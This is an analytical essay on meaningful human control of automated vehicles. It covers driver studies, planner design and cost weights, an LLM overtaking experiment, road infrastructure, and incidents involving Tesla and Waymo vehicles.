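George and colleagues tested whether the way a car shares the steering affects how well drivers handle a silent failure. Their 24 participants, aged 23 to 36 and mostly from the university, wore virtual-reality headsets and held a motorised steering wheel. The car kept to 50 km/h on a two-lane country road and overtook slower traffic while other vehicles approached in the opposite lane. At some point in every automated trial, it steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had failed to detect him, and only the driver could prevent a crash.

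Each participant drove four trials under each of two arrangements. In haptic shared control (HSC), the driver and the automation apply force to the wheel at the same time, and both forces affect the car. In traded control (TC), only one of them steers at a time. The automation stops steering as soon as the driver applies a slight force, and gradually resumes once the driver has relaxed for more than a second.

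Drivers reacted faster under HSC than under TC, by about 1.3 standard deviations, and kept a longer time to collision with the motorcyclist. They also intervened more often and with less force. The reaction-time result needs some caution because the researchers defined a reaction differently in the two arrangements. Under HSC, a reaction began when the driver's force started to oppose the automation's, and under TC, when the driver gained authority over the steering. A driver holding the wheel firmly could perhaps have met the HSC definition without noticing the motorcyclist. The difference in time to collision does not have this problem, but it was much smaller, about a third of a standard deviation.

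After each trial, the drivers rated the experience from 1 to 10. They rated HSC higher for control, understanding the car, working together with it, safety and trust. George and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory and did not correct for running many tests.

Drivers' ratings of how they felt were a poor guide to their behaviour. The researchers had predicted 15 links between what drivers did and what they felt, and the data confirmed one. The more a driver's steering conflicted with the automation's, the less he felt that the car understood him, though the car was following a path that the team had recorded beforehand. Another link was significant in the opposite direction from the prediction, with slower reactions going together with a stronger sense of control. The researchers suggest that a late reaction calls for a bigger correction, which may make the driver more aware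 of his own part in the outcome.

Tesla users show a similar gap on real roads. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) used the same 99 interviews as the later dissertation. They searched the transcripts for passages about accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane, and judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. This test applies the tracking condition only to the driver's own immediate reasons.

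In all 37 passages where drivers felt unsafe, the car had not done what they wanted. But it had also not done what they wanted in 13 of the 54 passages where they felt safe. Two drivers whose cars braked too suddenly or too late were not worried because they could easily take over, and one of them almost always kept a foot on the accelerator to be ready to do so. Others assumed that the car's decision was better than their own. One man's car had moved into lanes that did not look faster but turned out to be, and this had happened so often that he no longer thought it could be coincidence.

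Drivers who really are ready to intervene can reasonably feel safe for that reason. Trusting the automation is riskier, because drivers who have learnt that the car's odd manoeuvres usually turn out well have less reason to step in when one is a mistake. The interviews cannot show how often this happens, because they relied on drivers' memories and the researchers recruited participants through social media.

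### When drivers feel responsible

In his dissertation, Suryana returned to the interviews to examine tracing. He took his criteria from Tesla's instructions to users of Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, which warned that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, stay alert, be ready to correct the car and accept responsibility for it.

They generally knew all this, but their behaviour depended on how risky the drive felt. With FSD Beta, which also drove in towns, many described themselves as very alert. With Autopilot, which they used mainly on motorways, they relaxed, looked at the scenery or rested one hand on the wheel. Suryana concludes that neither system was fully under meaningful human control. Whichever system they used, the drivers who discussed responsibility agreed that a crash would be their fault, and one added that blaming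 Autopilot would not help him in court.

Doctoral candidates at Dutch universities publish a list of short propositions for examiners to challenge. One of Suryana's, based partly on this chapter, is that an operator will keep feeling responsible only if he continuously perceives the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is right, designers have a problem, because every improvement in safety would weaken the driver's sense of responsibility, and nobody would deliberately make a car frightening to restore it.

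The interviews support a weaker claim. A sense of danger kept drivers alert, but they accepted responsibility even when they were relaxed. The simulator study, of which Suryana was a joint first author, also seems to count against the proposition. Its participants rated their responsibility as high under both HSC and TC, and the researchers concluded that telling people about their responsibility beforehand had been enough. However, the car was on course to hit a motorcyclist in every automated trial, so participants never had a chance to find it safe. Some did say they felt less responsible on straight, quiet stretches. To test the proposition properly, researchers would need to follow drivers through months in which nothing went wrong.

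Whichever view is right, feeling responsible does not make a driver able to act on that responsibility. A driver who sincerely accepts the blame can still be in a moral crumple zone, held responsible for a failure they had little control over.

### Monitoring, interfaces and training

The obvious remedy is for the car to monitor the driver. Tesla's systems checked for hands by sensing force on the steering wheel, but the interviews show that this was weak evidence of attention. One driver let the weight of his hand satisfy the sensor, another jiggled the wheel when prompted, and some admitted to attaching weights. Suryana recommends combining several kinds of check, with stricter reminders on motorways, where drivers relax, and fewer in towns. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes would be harder to fool, but it could only detect where he was looking, and a tired person can look straight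 at a van without taking it in. Suryana makes a similar point about research methods when he writes that tracing "cannot be inferred from behaviour alone".

Better interfaces can help drivers with noticing and understanding. Several Tesla users liked the screen that displays the vehicles their car has detected, because they could compare it with the road and spot what was missing. Suryana suggests that cars should also explain why they have braked or issued a warning. With HSC, drivers get similar information through their hands, feeling the car begin to turn before it has gone far. Yet Santoni de Sio and colleagues, drawing on a survey of 340 papers about such interfaces, judged the field to be still at an early stage. Most of the work concerned visual displays, even though drivers already need their eyes for driving.

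Experts disagree about training. In the Delft team's focus group, 11 Dutch driving examiners objected that nobody is responsible, or feels responsible, for making sure buyers understand the assistance systems in their cars. However, they did not want monitoring to become part of driver training, because it takes extensive practice and personal qualities that not everyone has. They also thought monitoring should not be a key part of the driver's job. Some preferred to let people learn from experience, which leaves open who is responsible while they are still learning.

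The participants in the 2025 workshop wanted more training. They considered existing driving tests out of date and proposed regularly reassessing drivers of automated vehicles, perhaps after major software updates, and having them practise in simulators as airline pilots do. Both groups were small and offered professional opinion. The disagreement is about whether ordinary people can learn to monitor well. Training can teach a driver that his car misses stationary vehicles, but it is much less likely to keep him watching for one in the third hour of a motorway journey. Paid test drivers have also failed to stay attentive, as in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

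Workshop participants also called for cars that stay safe when the driver fails to respond. That may be the most dependable remedy, but it relies less on the driver and leaves the problem to the car's designers.

### The case for the supervising driver

Some evidence suggests that attentive drivers supervise better than all this implies. Wang and Zhou reviewed 6,206 take-overs by hand from recordings they had collected, leaving out those in which the driver simply wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. In 65.6% of the cases where the driver braked or steered, the driver had begun to do so before the automation switched off.

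Drivers also seem to have intervened for good reasons. Wang and Zhou modelled drivers' braking from what they did after taking over, then used the model to estimate what a person would have done in the moments before. The model relied mainly on "looming", or how fast the gap to the vehicle ahead is closing relative to the length of the gap. Drivers were more likely to take over when the automation allowed more looming than a human driver would have, apparently because they noticed it was braking too late.

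Some Tesla users believed automation made them better at watching the road. They no longer had to make small steering corrections, so they looked further ahead and checked their mirrors more often. One user with no peripheral vision on the right relied on the blind-spot display to avoid merging into other cars.

However, the recordings all contain a take-over, so they provide no measure of how often drivers failed to step in when they should have. The 65.6% is also less impressive than it sounds, because drivers commonly switch the automation off by pressing the brake. The published recordings show the road but not the driver, so it is impossible to tell from them whether monitoring had kept these people attentive. The drivers may also have been unusual, since many had volunteered recordings made with openpilot, driving software that enthusiasts add to their own cars.

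Even so, the study is good evidence that many level 2 drivers notice trouble and respond to it without prompting. It is much less reassuring about level 3. The drivers in the study reacted to a gap they could see closing. A level 3 driver who is reading, as the system permits, will not see the gap closing and has only the seconds allowed by the takeover request to respond.

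## The vehicle: how designers' decisions reach the road

When automation is driving, the car acts on choices that people made months or years earlier. In a traditional design, the software carries out those choices in four stages. Perception turns data from cameras and radar into a list of objects, prediction estimates where they will go, planning selects a path, and actuation converts the path into steering, braking and acceleration.

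### From the camera to the brakes

Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road with a solid centre line that it may not cross. The manufacturer's managers and engineers chose to include roads like this in the operational design domain (ODD). If they had limited the feature to motorways, the car would never have met the cyclist while driving itself.

Perception software typically gives each possible object a confidence score, and an engineer sets the threshold above which the car treats the object as real. A low threshold may make the car brake for shadows, while a high one may make it miss a cyclist at dusk. The people who choose the training images also affect what the car detects, because a network trained on few images of cargo bikes may not recognise one. Calvert and colleagues question whether developers design learned systems to serve human reasons or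 only to reach a minimum level of accuracy. An accuracy target can count missing a cyclist and missing a traffic cone as equal errors, although any driver would consider missing the cyclist worse.

An engineer has to decide how many seconds ahead the prediction software should look and how far a cyclist might swerve. The car will pass too close if she allows for very little swerving, and will never pass if she allows for a great deal.

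In the planning stage, engineers have to weigh competing aims against each other. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, simulated a car behind a cyclist on such a road. Their planner gives each possible path a cost and selects the cheapest:

cost = w₁ × length + w₂ × lack of smoothness + w₃ × closeness to obstacles + w₄ × breaches of traffic rules

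An engineer sets the four weights. By default w₄ is so large that the planner treats the oncoming lane much like a solid obstacle, so the simulated car followed the cyclist for the whole 35-second trip. Whoever set w₄ had made a decision that applied to every cyclist on every such road, perhaps without having cyclists in mind, and nobody had made one about this cyclist in particular.

In the actuation stage, a controller calculates the steering and acceleration needed to keep the car near its path, within limits that engineers have set. A low limit on braking makes the ride more comfortable but lengthens the stopping distance. A speed cap may come from a legislator, the company or the owner. Designers can also remove a safeguard at this stage, as Uber did when it disabled emergency braking on the test car in the Tempe crash.

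Someone makes each of these choices, but the choices depend on one another. The engineer who tunes the planner relies on the perception team to find the cyclist, while the perception team may assume that the planner leaves a margin for late detections. Calvert and colleagues point out that each subsystem has its own objective, whereas human reasons apply to the car as a whole. Suryana likewise argues in his dissertation that tracking has to operate in every component, from perception to control. The division of labour also makes tracing harder, because an engineer can understand her own module thoroughly and still be unable to predict what the car will do.

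### Human reasons plus a margin

In their chapter on the integrated framework, Calvert and colleagues sum up the designers' task in one line:

reasons of the driving automation → human reasons + b

Here b is a safety buffer that allows for any mismatch between the two sets of reasons. The chapter's examples are extra time for a take-over and asking the driver or passenger to confirm a manoeuvre. For the cyclist, b might be half a metre of clearance beyond what most cyclists want.

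The chapter's equation works more like a design rule. The arrow means that designers should make the car's built-in reasons resemble human ones as closely as they can. The rule has no unit for measuring a reason and no method for measuring the mismatch. It also doesn't specify how large b should be or who should choose it.

Adding a buffer can create other risks. A wider pass protects the cyclist but takes the car further into the oncoming lane. Hesitant driving can also surprise other people. The same chapter reports that other drivers regularly rear-ended Google's early self-driving cars when they were stopped or barely moving. The rule is still useful because somebody has to choose a margin, and an investigator can later ask who chose it and why.

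### A car that learns to overtake

Calvert and Mecacci went further in 2020 and tried to calculate meaningful human control. They simulated a level 4 car that meets a cyclist 200 times and learns when to overtake. Its score has three parts:

- meaningful human control = tracking + tracing
- tracking = safety + duration
- tracing = knowledge × capacity

Safety is scored from 0 to 1. It rises with the car's distance from the cyclist and from the centre line, and falls with the car's speed. Duration represents the driver's wish for a short trip, and falls the longer the car takes to pass the cyclist. Knowledge starts at 0.4 and rises towards 1 with each encounter. Capacity depends on the car's record. It is 1 if every pass has gone well and 0.9 if one in ten has gone badly.

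The car overtakes when 2 × knowledge × capacity × safety is greater than duration. If duration has fallen to 0.6, the car needs a safety score above 0.75 to overtake on its first encounter. A very experienced car with a perfect record only needs a score above 0.3.

The cyclist weaves along at 4 metres per second, while the car's target speed is 12. The car has a minute to pass. It cannot abort a pass once it has started, and the cyclist sometimes swerves into its path. The program records this as a bad experience and adds a centimetre to the gap the car aims for in future. Over the 200 encounters, bad experiences became rarer, the car passed sooner and the control score rose.

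Part of that rise was built in, because knowledge increases with every encounter, whatever happens. This knowledge is also the wrong kind for tracing, which requires a person who understands the system. Calvert and Mecacci count the experience of the "vehicle/driver" and assume that the driver or designers know their own role. A car could therefore receive a high tracing score even if no engineer had looked at its record.

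Another worry is that the decision rule requires less safety the longer the car waits, because duration falls during the wait. Human drivers may behave like this, but it is doubtful that a designer should copy them.

Adding tracking to tracing is another weak point. Safety, duration and tracing can each reach about 1, so a car with no tracing could still score about 2 out of 3, although the original theory requires both tracking and tracing. Calvert and Mecacci acknowledge that they had no evidence for adding the two instead of multiplying them. They do multiply knowledge by capacity because they consider each irrelevant without the other, and the same argument seems to apply to tracking and tracing.

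There also seems to be an error in the published safety formula:

safety = [log(gap to cyclist ÷ speed) + log(gap to centre line ÷ speed)] ÷ 5

In the simulation, the gaps in metres are always smaller than the speed in metres per second, so both logarithms are negative. The model would then set safety to 0, and the car would never overtake. The car did overtake, so the code presumably differed from the formula.

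Calvert and Mecacci present the case as a demonstration and call many of their choices arbitrary. They left out norms, values, moral standards and law because these were too complex to quantify, which removes most of the distal end of the proximity scale. They also doubt that anyone could measure control on an absolute scale, and think numbers make more sense for comparisons, such as whether control has increased since last year or which of two people is more aware of her role.

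### Scores for the cyclist and the policymaker

Two later models in Suryana's dissertation include more people. In the first, the simulation of the narrow road, Suryana and colleagues added a supervising program to the planner. This program continually scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 on behalf of three people.

| Person | Reason | When the score falls |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | Compliance with lane rules | The car crosses the centre line |
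| Cyclist | Safety and comfort | The car is within 8 metres, and more so after 5 seconds at that distance |
| Driver | A quick trip | The car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist |

If any score drops below 0.7, the program makes the planner find a new path, and the planner can then reduce the weight on traffic rules. In the simulation, the driver's score dropped below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The car crossed the line, passed the cyclist and finished the trip in 18 seconds instead of 35.

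The team based its thresholds on studies of cyclists and drivers, but how fast each score falls is adjustable. At the rate the team used, the policymaker's score stays above 0.7 until the car is almost 1.8 metres over the centre line, which few traffic police would call acceptable compliance.

The trigger detects that the car is neglecting somebody, but Suryana and colleagues say it does not resolve conflicts between people's reasons. The planner's weights still determine what happens next. An investigator would therefore have to trace the designers' choices of both the original weights and the rule for relaxing them.

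The result also fits awkwardly with another part of the dissertation. Suryana asked experts on automated vehicles about the same kind of situation and drew three guidelines from their answers:

1. The safety of the most vulnerable road users comes first.
2. The car should obey the law by default, and depart from it only when obedience would conflict with the safety of vulnerable people or with collective interests, and only if it can do so safely.
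3. Any departure should serve the public good and not merely the convenience of the people in the car.

In the simulation, the driver's impatience triggered the illegal pass. The cyclist's growing discomfort at having a car behind him would have been a better justification, but the pass did not depend on it.

The second model chooses between paths. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, compared a close pass, a medium one, a wide one and staying behind the cyclist. They averaged each person's score over the path, multiplied that average by a weight for the person, and added up the results. With equal weights, the close pass scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

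That result is uncomfortable if the cyclist's safety comes first. It probably comes from the averaging, since a close pass frightens the cyclist for a moment, while a car that stays behind annoys two people for much longer. Small changes in the weights could also change which option ranks first, and the model does not specify which weights are right.

To discourage designers from ignoring anyone, the team multiplied the total by a "balance function", which equals 1 when all the weights are equal and 0 when any weight is zero. But the function depends only on the weights, so it multiplies the scores of all four paths by the same number. Although it can show that a designer has neglected the cyclist, it cannot make the car choose a path that treats him better.

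The main advantage of this model for tracing is that the priorities are explicit. The team suggests that an analyst could work backwards from the path a car took to the weights that may have produced it. She would still need the company's records to find out who set the weights.

### Changing the car after sale

A manufacturer can revise any of these choices after the car is on the road. Calvert and colleagues distinguish two main ways control can improve over time. In explicit distal updating, someone outside the car makes a deliberate change, for example by sending new software or training the driver. In implicit proximal updating, the driver or the automation learns from experience, like a driver who keeps a longer gap after a near miss.

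In one of their cases, Tesla originally blocked video games on the central screen while a car was moving, but changed this at the end of 2020. It said that only passengers should play, yet nothing stopped a driver from playing while the automation steered. In late 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating more than half a million cars. Within a week, Tesla released an update that locked the games whenever the car was in motion. In the same year, Mercedes-Benz discovered that some of its cars could accidentally show television and internet content while being driven, reported the problem to NHTSA and recalled the cars.

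Both companies fixed the problem through explicit distal updating, Mercedes-Benz on its own initiative and Tesla under pressure from the press and the regulator. Calvert and colleagues define this kind of updating as an improvement in control. But Tesla's decision to allow the games was just as deliberate, and it made it harder for the driver to supervise. Learning from experience can also reduce control if it makes a driver complacent.

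Updates complicate tracing because a driver may have learnt the car's limits under one version and be driving another. An investigator has to establish which version was running, who approved it and what the driver knew about it. Giving drivers written update notes may not be enough, because such notes are much closer to a manual than to training. Calvert and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Shaw and colleagues in which drivers who had only read a manual took almost ten times as long to give the road their full attention as drivers with special training.

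If a car learned by itself after it was sold, nobody would approve the changes, which is what worried Matthias. In 2023 Calvert and colleagues thought cars with fully self-taught motion control were still very far off. Learned driving has since reached the road in a different form. In 2024, for instance, Tesla released a version of Full Self-Driving in which a single neural network handled city streets. Engineers train such a network at the company and send it out as an update, so people approve each version, though they may not know everything that has changed.

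### One network instead of four stages

An "end-to-end" network takes in sensor data and produces driving actions directly, without separate stages for engineers to inspect. It may have no weight like w₄ that someone chose. If the human drivers in the training data often crossed solid lines to pass cyclists, the network may do the same, although nobody at the company decided it should.

Several choices can still be traced to particular people. Somebody selected the training data, and somebody else defined what counted as good driving during training. Managers set the ODD and approved the release, and engineers may have added fixed limits on speed or braking outside the network. But an investigator can no longer attribute a particular manoeuvre to a particular setting. She may find only that the data team never checked how the drivers in its data behaved around cyclists. People can be responsible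 for such an omission, even though it is not a decision.

Some newer models, called vision-language models, seem to offer a way round this. They take images and text as input and produce text, so a developer can ask one why it recommends overtaking. But the explanation may be a rationalisation that had no influence on the recommendation. Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) therefore tested in *CARE-Drive* whether giving a model human reasons changes what it recommends.

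Researchers gave three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and its smaller mini and nano versions, a simulated view of a cyclist on a road with a double solid line. The accompanying text described speeds, distances and the 24 seconds the car had spent behind the cyclist. Each model had to choose between overtaking and staying behind. Some prompts also included 13 kinds of reason from interviews with experts, such as safety, comfort, efficiency and compliance with rules, with avoiding physical harm always first. Most of the experts had favoured overtaking in this situation.

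None of the models chose to overtake when the prompt left out the reasons. When it included them, GPT-4.1 overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when the prompt also told it to reason step by step or to compare the two options. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4.1 mini overtook in 15 to 28 runs and GPT-4.1 nano in 0 to 11.

The team then added an oncoming car and ran GPT-4.1 in each of 120 combinations of conditions, 30 times per combination. The table gives the estimated effect of changing one condition at a time. An odds ratio above 1 means the change made overtaking more likely.

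| Condition | Odds ratio | Estimated chance of overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 12.4% |
| Oncoming car 8.5 seconds from a collision, instead of 1.7 | 20.4 | 74.3% |
| Another vehicle waiting behind | 3.8 | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 0.42 | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds behind the cyclist, instead of 12 | 0.95 (not significant) | 11.9% |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.015 | 0.2% |

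The response to the oncoming car is reassuring. A hurried passenger made overtaking less likely, which Suryana and colleagues had not expected, but under the experts' third guideline a passenger's convenience is a poor reason to break the law.

The last row is the most troubling because a request for a shorter explanation almost eliminated overtaking, even though it gave the model no information about the traffic. On an empty road, the request had the opposite effect, raising the overtaking rate from 77% to 97% when the model compared the two options. Explanations with no length limit would also be impractical in a moving car, because they took 17 to 20 seconds to generate, longer than the largest gap in oncoming traffic that the team tested.

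The experiment shows that a block of text about human reasons can change a model's choice, but not which reasons mattered, because the prompt always included all 13 and the team did not try an equally long text about something else. The team also picked the prompt style that agreed best with the experts, which favoured overtaking from the start. The models were general-purpose, already outdated by 2026, and looked at still images, so a network trained to drive could behave quite differently.

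### Testing instead of inspection

A developer could reply that nobody needs to inspect each decision. A licensing authority tests a taxi driver's driving without examining her brain, and her employer monitors her record. A manufacturer could likewise test a network, monitor its record and present the results in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Delft theory gives this reply some support, since good testing can give somebody the understanding that tracing requires, even without an account of every calculation.

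In a related proposal, Suryana and colleagues' study of the four paths suggests that regulators could score a car's planned behaviour before approving a model for sale, without access to the company's source code. They say the method would also suit end-to-end systems. *CARE-Drive*, which shares several authors with that study, says that such methods need intermediate steps that end-to-end models do not expose. Whether the method suits an end-to-end system probably depends on what the network produces. A regulator can score a planned path, but there is no plan to score if the network produces only steering and braking commands.

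Most tests measure outcomes such as collisions, but a car can avoid a collision for the wrong reason, just as the image classifier identified wolves by the snow. Tests like *CARE-Drive* are better at detecting this because they change one condition at a time. But *CARE-Drive* needed 3,600 runs to examine one manoeuvre with one oncoming car.

A safety case also depends on its assumptions about people. Aviation has far more experience with safety cases than the car industry, yet regulators had certified the Boeing 737 Max before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Calvert and colleagues list several factors, including faulty sensors, poor design and testing, and pilots who did not know the aircraft had a new automatic control system.

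When engineers change a braking limit in a car whose driving software has separate stages, they know roughly where to look for side effects. But retraining a network can change any part of its behaviour, so test results for the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. Testing can replace inspection for tracing only if someone repeats the tests for each release, understands what they leave out, and accepts being accountable for the decision to release.

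## Roads, signals and traffic: control from outside the vehicle

A company can test its software carefully, but the car will run on roads that other people design, paint and repair. The road authority, the public body in charge of a road, influences every vehicle on it. When one of its engineers puts a solid line down the middle of a narrow road, she decides that nobody should overtake there. The line conveys her decision to every passing driver and camera, perhaps long after she has changed jobs.

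Signs, signals and markings work only if a person or a machine reads them correctly, whereas a crash barrier stops a car even when its driver is asleep and its cameras have failed. Digital infrastructure reaches the car's software directly, through maps, roadside radio messages and traffic management centres, where an authority's staff monitor traffic. Calvert and colleagues note that these systems can give a vehicle either information or explicit instructions. The difference affects responsibility. If an operator reports that a lane is closed, the car's designers still determine how it leaves the lane, but an operator who orders the car to change lanes has made part of the driving decision.

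### A speed limit on its way to the brakes

Suppose an authority has to repair a motorway bridge and lowers the limit there from 100 to 70 km/h for three nights. The decision can reach an automated car through a sign or through a digital map, and it can get lost at every step:

1. An official signs the order, with a place, a start and an end. If the works overrun and she forgets to extend it, the limit lapses while people are still working on the bridge.
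2. A contractor puts up the signs. He may place one where lorries hide it, or leave it standing after the bridge has reopened.
3. A clerk enters the limit in the authority's traffic database. If he picks the wrong carriageway, the sign and the data disagree from the start.
4. A map company collects the data and sends it to cars. A car that last updated its map on Sunday will not have a limit that began on Monday.
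5. The car's camera reads the sign, or fails to. Sever and Contissa (2024), in *Automated driving regulations*, list damaged signs, signs that someone has altered with stickers, and outdated maps among the technical obstacles to automated driving.
6. The software compares 70 from the camera with 100 from the map and picks one, using a rule that an engineer wrote long before.
7. The planner lowers the target speed and the controller brakes, unless a level 2 driver keeps his foot on the accelerator.

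The engineer's rule in step 6 is hard to get right. If the car always follows the lower limit, a forgotten sign will make it slow to 70 among traffic doing 100, but if it always follows the map, it will drive through the works at full speed.

A car also needs to know the limit early enough to slow down. Slowing gently from 100 to 70 km/h, by 2 metres per second every second, takes about four seconds and 98 metres. If the limit is in its map, the car can start slowing before it reaches the sign. If it relies on its camera and reads the sign only on reaching it, it will be almost 100 metres into the roadworks before it has slowed to 70 km/h.

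The official knows why the limit exists, but she doesn't know how any particular car chooses between a sign and a map. The engineer who does know has never heard of the bridge. The official also doesn't usually find out whether the cars received her decision.

Something similar seems to have happened in California in late 2026. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo taxis entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether automated vehicles may use public roads, found that such incursions kept recurring despite corrective measures. On 11 November it barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo stressed that the Highway 101 incident had involved no collisions or injuries. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways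 After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the company also stopped freeway driving in every other market where it had offered freeway rides. The closure had not kept the cars out of one stretch of road, so the state imposed a permit condition that covered every freeway in California, a more distal and much less targeted form of control.

### Levels of support from the road

Roads differ in how much they support automated vehicles. The European research project INFRAMIX, which ran trials on motorways in Austria and Spain, proposed five levels of Infrastructure Support for Automated Driving (ISAD). The levels run from E (least support) to A (most), and each includes everything in the levels below it.

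| ISAD level | What the road operator adds | What this means for the temporary limit |
|---|---|---|
| E, conventional infrastructure | No digital information | The car has to read the sign |
| D, static digital information | A digital map with permanent signs | The map gives the old limit, so the car still has to read the sign |
| C, dynamic digital information | Current data on variable signs, roadworks, incidents and weather | The car can receive the limit as data |
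| B, cooperative perception | Real-time data from roadside sensors on individual vehicles | The car can also learn of a queue beyond the bridge |
| A, cooperative driving | Guidance on speed, gaps and lanes | The operator can advise the car when to slow down and which lane to use |

A level applies to a stretch of road rather than a whole country, and it describes what the road operator supplies, whether or not vehicles use it. A car that cannot receive the data gets no extra benefit from a level C motorway. The higher levels also create new dependencies between vehicles and infrastructure. Calvert and colleagues report that software updates are difficult to coordinate between automated buses or mining vehicles and the infrastructure around them.

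In 2026 ISAD is still mainly a tool for research and planning, and no general rule requires a road to reach a given level before automated cars may use it. Most roads reach level D at most. Some European motorways transmit roadworks warnings to cars with the right receiver, which is part of level C, but levels A and B are still mostly limited to trials. Sever and Contissa observed in 2024 that both established carmakers and newcomers such as Waymo relied on technology inside the vehicle. Their example of an approach that also uses the road was a test track in Berlin.

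Widespread use of level A would change who is responsible for what. At level E, the road authority is responsible for the condition of its signs and road markings. At level A, a traffic manager's choice of speed or lane could affect a car within seconds, which would make her almost as proximal as a driver.

### The lane lines and the barrier at Mountain View

On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X was travelling on Autopilot along US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. Just before a left-hand exit, the painted lines spread apart to enclose a "gore", a triangle of road where nobody is supposed to drive. The car steered into the gore as though it were a lane, accelerated to about 114 km/h and hit the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver.

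The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, published its report in 2020. The lines around the gore were worn, which probably made it easier for the car's vision system to follow the wrong one. But the NTSB attributed the steering to the limitations of Tesla's software and did not mention the markings in its statement of probable cause. It also blamed the driver's lack of response, saying he relied too heavily on Autopilot and was probably distracted by a game on his phone. It found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash. Data from the car showed that Autopilot had steered towards the same gore on earlier trips and that the driver had corrected it.

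A crash attenuator, a device that collapses to absorb the force of an impact, should have protected the end of the barrier, but another car had crushed the attenuator 11 days earlier. The California Highway Patrol had not reported the damage, and the state's transportation department, Caltrans, had systemic problems repairing such damage on time. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla's driver would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been working. It therefore listed these failures as contributing to the severity of his injuries, not to the crash itself.

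Tracing leads to different people for the markings and for the barrier. A Caltrans maintenance manager can easily meet the first half of the tracing condition, because she needs no knowledge of automation to understand that a crushed attenuator won't protect drivers who leave the road there. The person who schedules repainting is much less able to meet it. He knows that worn lines are bad for everyone, but he cannot tell which ones will make a particular version of a company's software steer wrongly. Tesla was better placed to find that out, since its cars passed the spot regularly and at least one driver had repeatedly had to correct the steering.

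### Weather, light and other road users

The environment affects what a car does without controlling it, so the useful question is which person ought to have anticipated it.

Designers are often responsible when a vehicle fails to handle its surroundings. Sever and Contissa mention that Volvo's software could recognise caribou, deer and elk, but not kangaroos. Kangaroos are part of the environment on Australian roads, but someone chose which animals to train the software on. Sever and Contissa also attribute the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 partly to a brightly lit sky, against which neither the driver nor the car detected the lorry. Bright skies are common enough that a designer should expect them.

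The purpose of the ODD is also to anticipate the conditions. In California the manufacturer specifies it and the DMV reviews it, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). If a company includes heavy rain and the DMV approves, people in both organisations have judged that the car can manage in it. But an ODD cannot specify how deep the water will be on a given street on a given morning, so somebody also has to follow the forecast.

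Two storms in November 2026 show how much the timing of the decision to pause service matters. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo had tracked the first storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service around 11 a.m. By then one of its cars had blocked traffic at a flooded junction, and the storm disabled another elsewhere in the city. Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026) reports that five days later the company paused its San Francisco service from 4 a.m. because more storms were on the way. Someone at Waymo had presumably decided that it was a mistake to wait for flooding.

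Other road users, unlike the weather, can be at fault. A driver who runs a red light may be to blame for a crash, but he doesn't control the automated car he hits. Its designers cannot predict what he will do on a given day, but they know that some drivers run red lights and have to plan for it.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark and so no longer conveyed anyone's decision about who should go first. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and then takes its turn.

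Waymo (2026) described another procedure in its answers to the Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator of its passenger service. At a dark signal, a car might request confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to proceed, and wait for the reply. This caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, the replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

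Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and the car drove on by itself after over 96% of them. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both misreported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled taxis, almost twice the number of Waymo cars in the area. Waymo also said that some stops happened away from dark signals and were caused by congestion or erratic drivers.

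A few days after the power cut, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It said the company had introduced the confirmation procedure early on, "out of an abundance of caution", and was now adapting it to a larger fleet. Confirmation requests from different cars normally arrive more or less independently, but in a power cut hundreds of cars meet dark signals at the same time, so a procedure that makes a single car more cautious can stop part of a fleet. The stops are fairly easy to trace, because someone at Waymo was in a position to work this out as the fleet grew.

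Outside experts came to similar conclusions. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, called the road conditions unusual but foreseeable. He suspected a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, and noticed that some of the taxis were blocking each other.

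The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the fire, police and emergency departments. The city counted 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city admits that it kept these records to run emergency services, and that the effect of the cars is difficult to separate from that of the power cut.

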